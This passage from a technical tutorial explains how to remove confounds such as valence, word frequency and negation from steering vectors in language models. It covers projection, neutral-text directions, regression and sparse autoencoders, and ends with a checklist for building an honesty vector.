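| All | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.701 |

Removing half of the shared part helped with anger, but removing all of it left almost no anger. Any removal made the results for surprise worse, while full removal worked best for sadness. A researcher therefore has to test several amounts of removal for each concept.

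*RASteer* (2026), which is about erasing concepts from image generators, offers a rule for choosing how much of a confound to remove. If a share o of the vector's squared length lies along the directions to avoid, the method removes only a fraction 1 − o of that part. This keeps the edited vector close to the original when the overlap is large. In the invented case, however, 96% of the vector's squared length lies along valence, mostly because of contamination. The rule would leave nearly all of it in place, because it uses only the amount of overlap, which can't show whether the overlap belongs to the concept or to the confound.

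One projection may also remove too little, because the model can represent a confound along several directions. One remedy is to repeat the removal until a linear classifier can no longer detect the confound. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, warns that this can substantially damage other features that correlate with the confound.

### Neutral text and regression

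Some unwanted variation has no name. To remove it, Berg and Kaiser ran 96 emotionally neutral passages through each model and found the ten directions along which their activations varied most. They then deleted these from the difference between positive and negative passages:

v = (I − UᵀU)(h̄₊ − h̄₋)

The ten rows of U are the neutral directions, h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the two averages, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The method should remove differences in topic and style that also occur in neutral text. It can't be relied on to remove valence, because the neutral passages were chosen to have little of it. Scherbakov and colleagues consider it a partial remedy for badly matched texts.

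For an honesty vector from a template, the same template with other adjectives could serve as the neutral text. If these are "tall", "tired" and "French", their main directions will mostly reflect how the model handles descriptions of people in general. Including "kind" and "cruel" will probably make approval one of the directions, and the method will then remove it from the honesty vector.

Regression shows how much each known property contributes to a vector. The researcher puts several hundred adjectives into the template, scores each one with the honesty vector, and fits

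score(w) = β₀ + β₁ honesty(w) + β₂ valence(w) + β₃ log frequency(w) + β₄ prefix(w) + β₅ tokens(w) + e(w)

Here honesty(w) is people's average rating of how honest the adjective makes someone sound. Suppose that "honest" scores 8 points higher than "dishonest". Multiplying each coefficient by the difference between the two words might divide up the 8 points like this:

| Property | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
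|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Valence | +5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Log₁₀ frequency | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative prefix | −1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tokens | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

This vector would be half valence and less than a third honesty.

The same equation can also produce a new vector. The researcher fits it separately to each number in the activation, and the resulting honesty coefficients form a direction adjusted for the other properties. This method has the same limits as regression on reaction times. In particular, honesty and valence have to vary partly independently, so the list needs plenty of adjectives like "blunt" and "charming".

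### Taking vectors apart with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from many activations, and many of its directions turn out to correspond to recognisable concepts. It works in two steps:

f = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The first step calculates how much of each dictionary direction the activation h contains, and the function σ turns negative amounts into zero. The second step adds up the directions in these amounts to approximate h. The constants b₁ and b₂ are called biases.

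Decomposing a vector with a sparse autoencoder, for example to check whether an honesty vector also contains praise or negation, can give meaningless results. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) decomposed a vector for corrigibility in Gemma 2 2B and a vector of zeros. The strongest feature was the same for both, with a value of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zeros, and the next one had values of 36.3 and 35.9. The output mostly reflected the bias b₁.

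Ordinary activations have a large component that is present regardless of the text, and the bias compensates for it. Subtracting one activation from another cancels this component, so the bias has nothing left to offset. Scaling up the resulting vector doesn't restore the component.

The network also cannot assign negative amounts to features, which causes a separate problem. Of the features that were active on the prompts, 51.2% were more active on the non-corrigible side, so they should have negative amounts in the vector, but the network gives them zero. It may also give a positive amount to an unrelated feature that happens to point in the opposite direction to one of them. An honesty vector might consist largely of "less deceit", which the decomposition could not represent.

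Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the activations on each side and then subtracting the results. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep only the features that differ most between the two sides, rebuild the activations from those, and then take the difference of means. They tested six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, on 50 prompts each. On average, the plain vector produced the desired behaviour on an additional 19.7% of prompts, and the denoised vectors on an additional 19.0% to 23.3%, depending on how many features were kept. For sycophancy, denoising raised the figure from 16% to between 20% and 26%.

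These gains are modest for such small tests, and the method removes noise but not confounds. "Honest" and "dishonest" differ in praise and blame in every prompt, so features for praise and blame would be among the first the method keeps.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained a new autoencoder on the differences themselves, with a dictionary of only 16 directions. This avoids giving an autoencoder a kind of input it was not trained on. They paired each activation from answers to medical research questions with the most similar activation from answers to general instructions, then subtracted. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, this split the medical vector into directions for cell biology, treatments, diseases and talk of research studies.

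To check the directions, they steered the model on 128 unrelated instructions and had another model name the main concept that steering added to each answer. The average similarity between these names was 0.14 to 0.21 for the plain difference of means and 0.33 to 0.46 for the separate directions. Part of the improvement came from discarding directions that were hard to interpret.

This works because some medical texts are about cells and others about surgery, so the autoencoder can learn to separate the two. The differences between "honest" and "dishonest" vary much less, because the two words always differ in approval, prefix and frequency as well as in honesty. An autoencoder could represent all four differences as a single direction. To separate them, the researcher would have to train it on differences from many word pairs that contain the confounds in different proportions, which again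 depends on the choice of words.

### From choosing words to reporting results

A researcher who wants an honesty vector from short prompts could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which opposite matters, such as deceit, flattery or evasion, and whether approval counts as part of honesty. Otherwise the word pair settles the question of approval by accident.
2. Collect at least ten pairs, including some with the negative prefix on the honest side. This reduces negation and averages out the peculiarities of single words.
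3. Look up valence and frequency, count the tokens in the exact prompts, and write down the differences that remain. This step deals with frequency, length and shifts in token position.
4. Put equal numbers of true and false statements after each persona, which separates the assigned role from obedience to it.
5. Take the difference of means at a later token that both prompts share, in a middle layer, to limit the influence of the words' own identity.
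6. Divide the word pairs, rather than the prompts, into two halves and compare the resulting vectors. Low agreement means that individual words still matter too much.
7. Build vectors from "cheerful" and "miserable", "kind" and "cruel", and "tidy" and "untidy" in the same template. Test the honesty vector with none, half and all of each one removed, to measure its dependence on pleasantness, approval and negation.
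8. Test it on painful truths, comforting lies and lies that nobody asked for, with "yes" and "no" equally often the honest answer. These cases address valence, role-playing and answer labels.
9. Report every word pair tried, including the abandoned ones, and the results before and after each correction. This guards against the researcher's own preference for the list that worked best.
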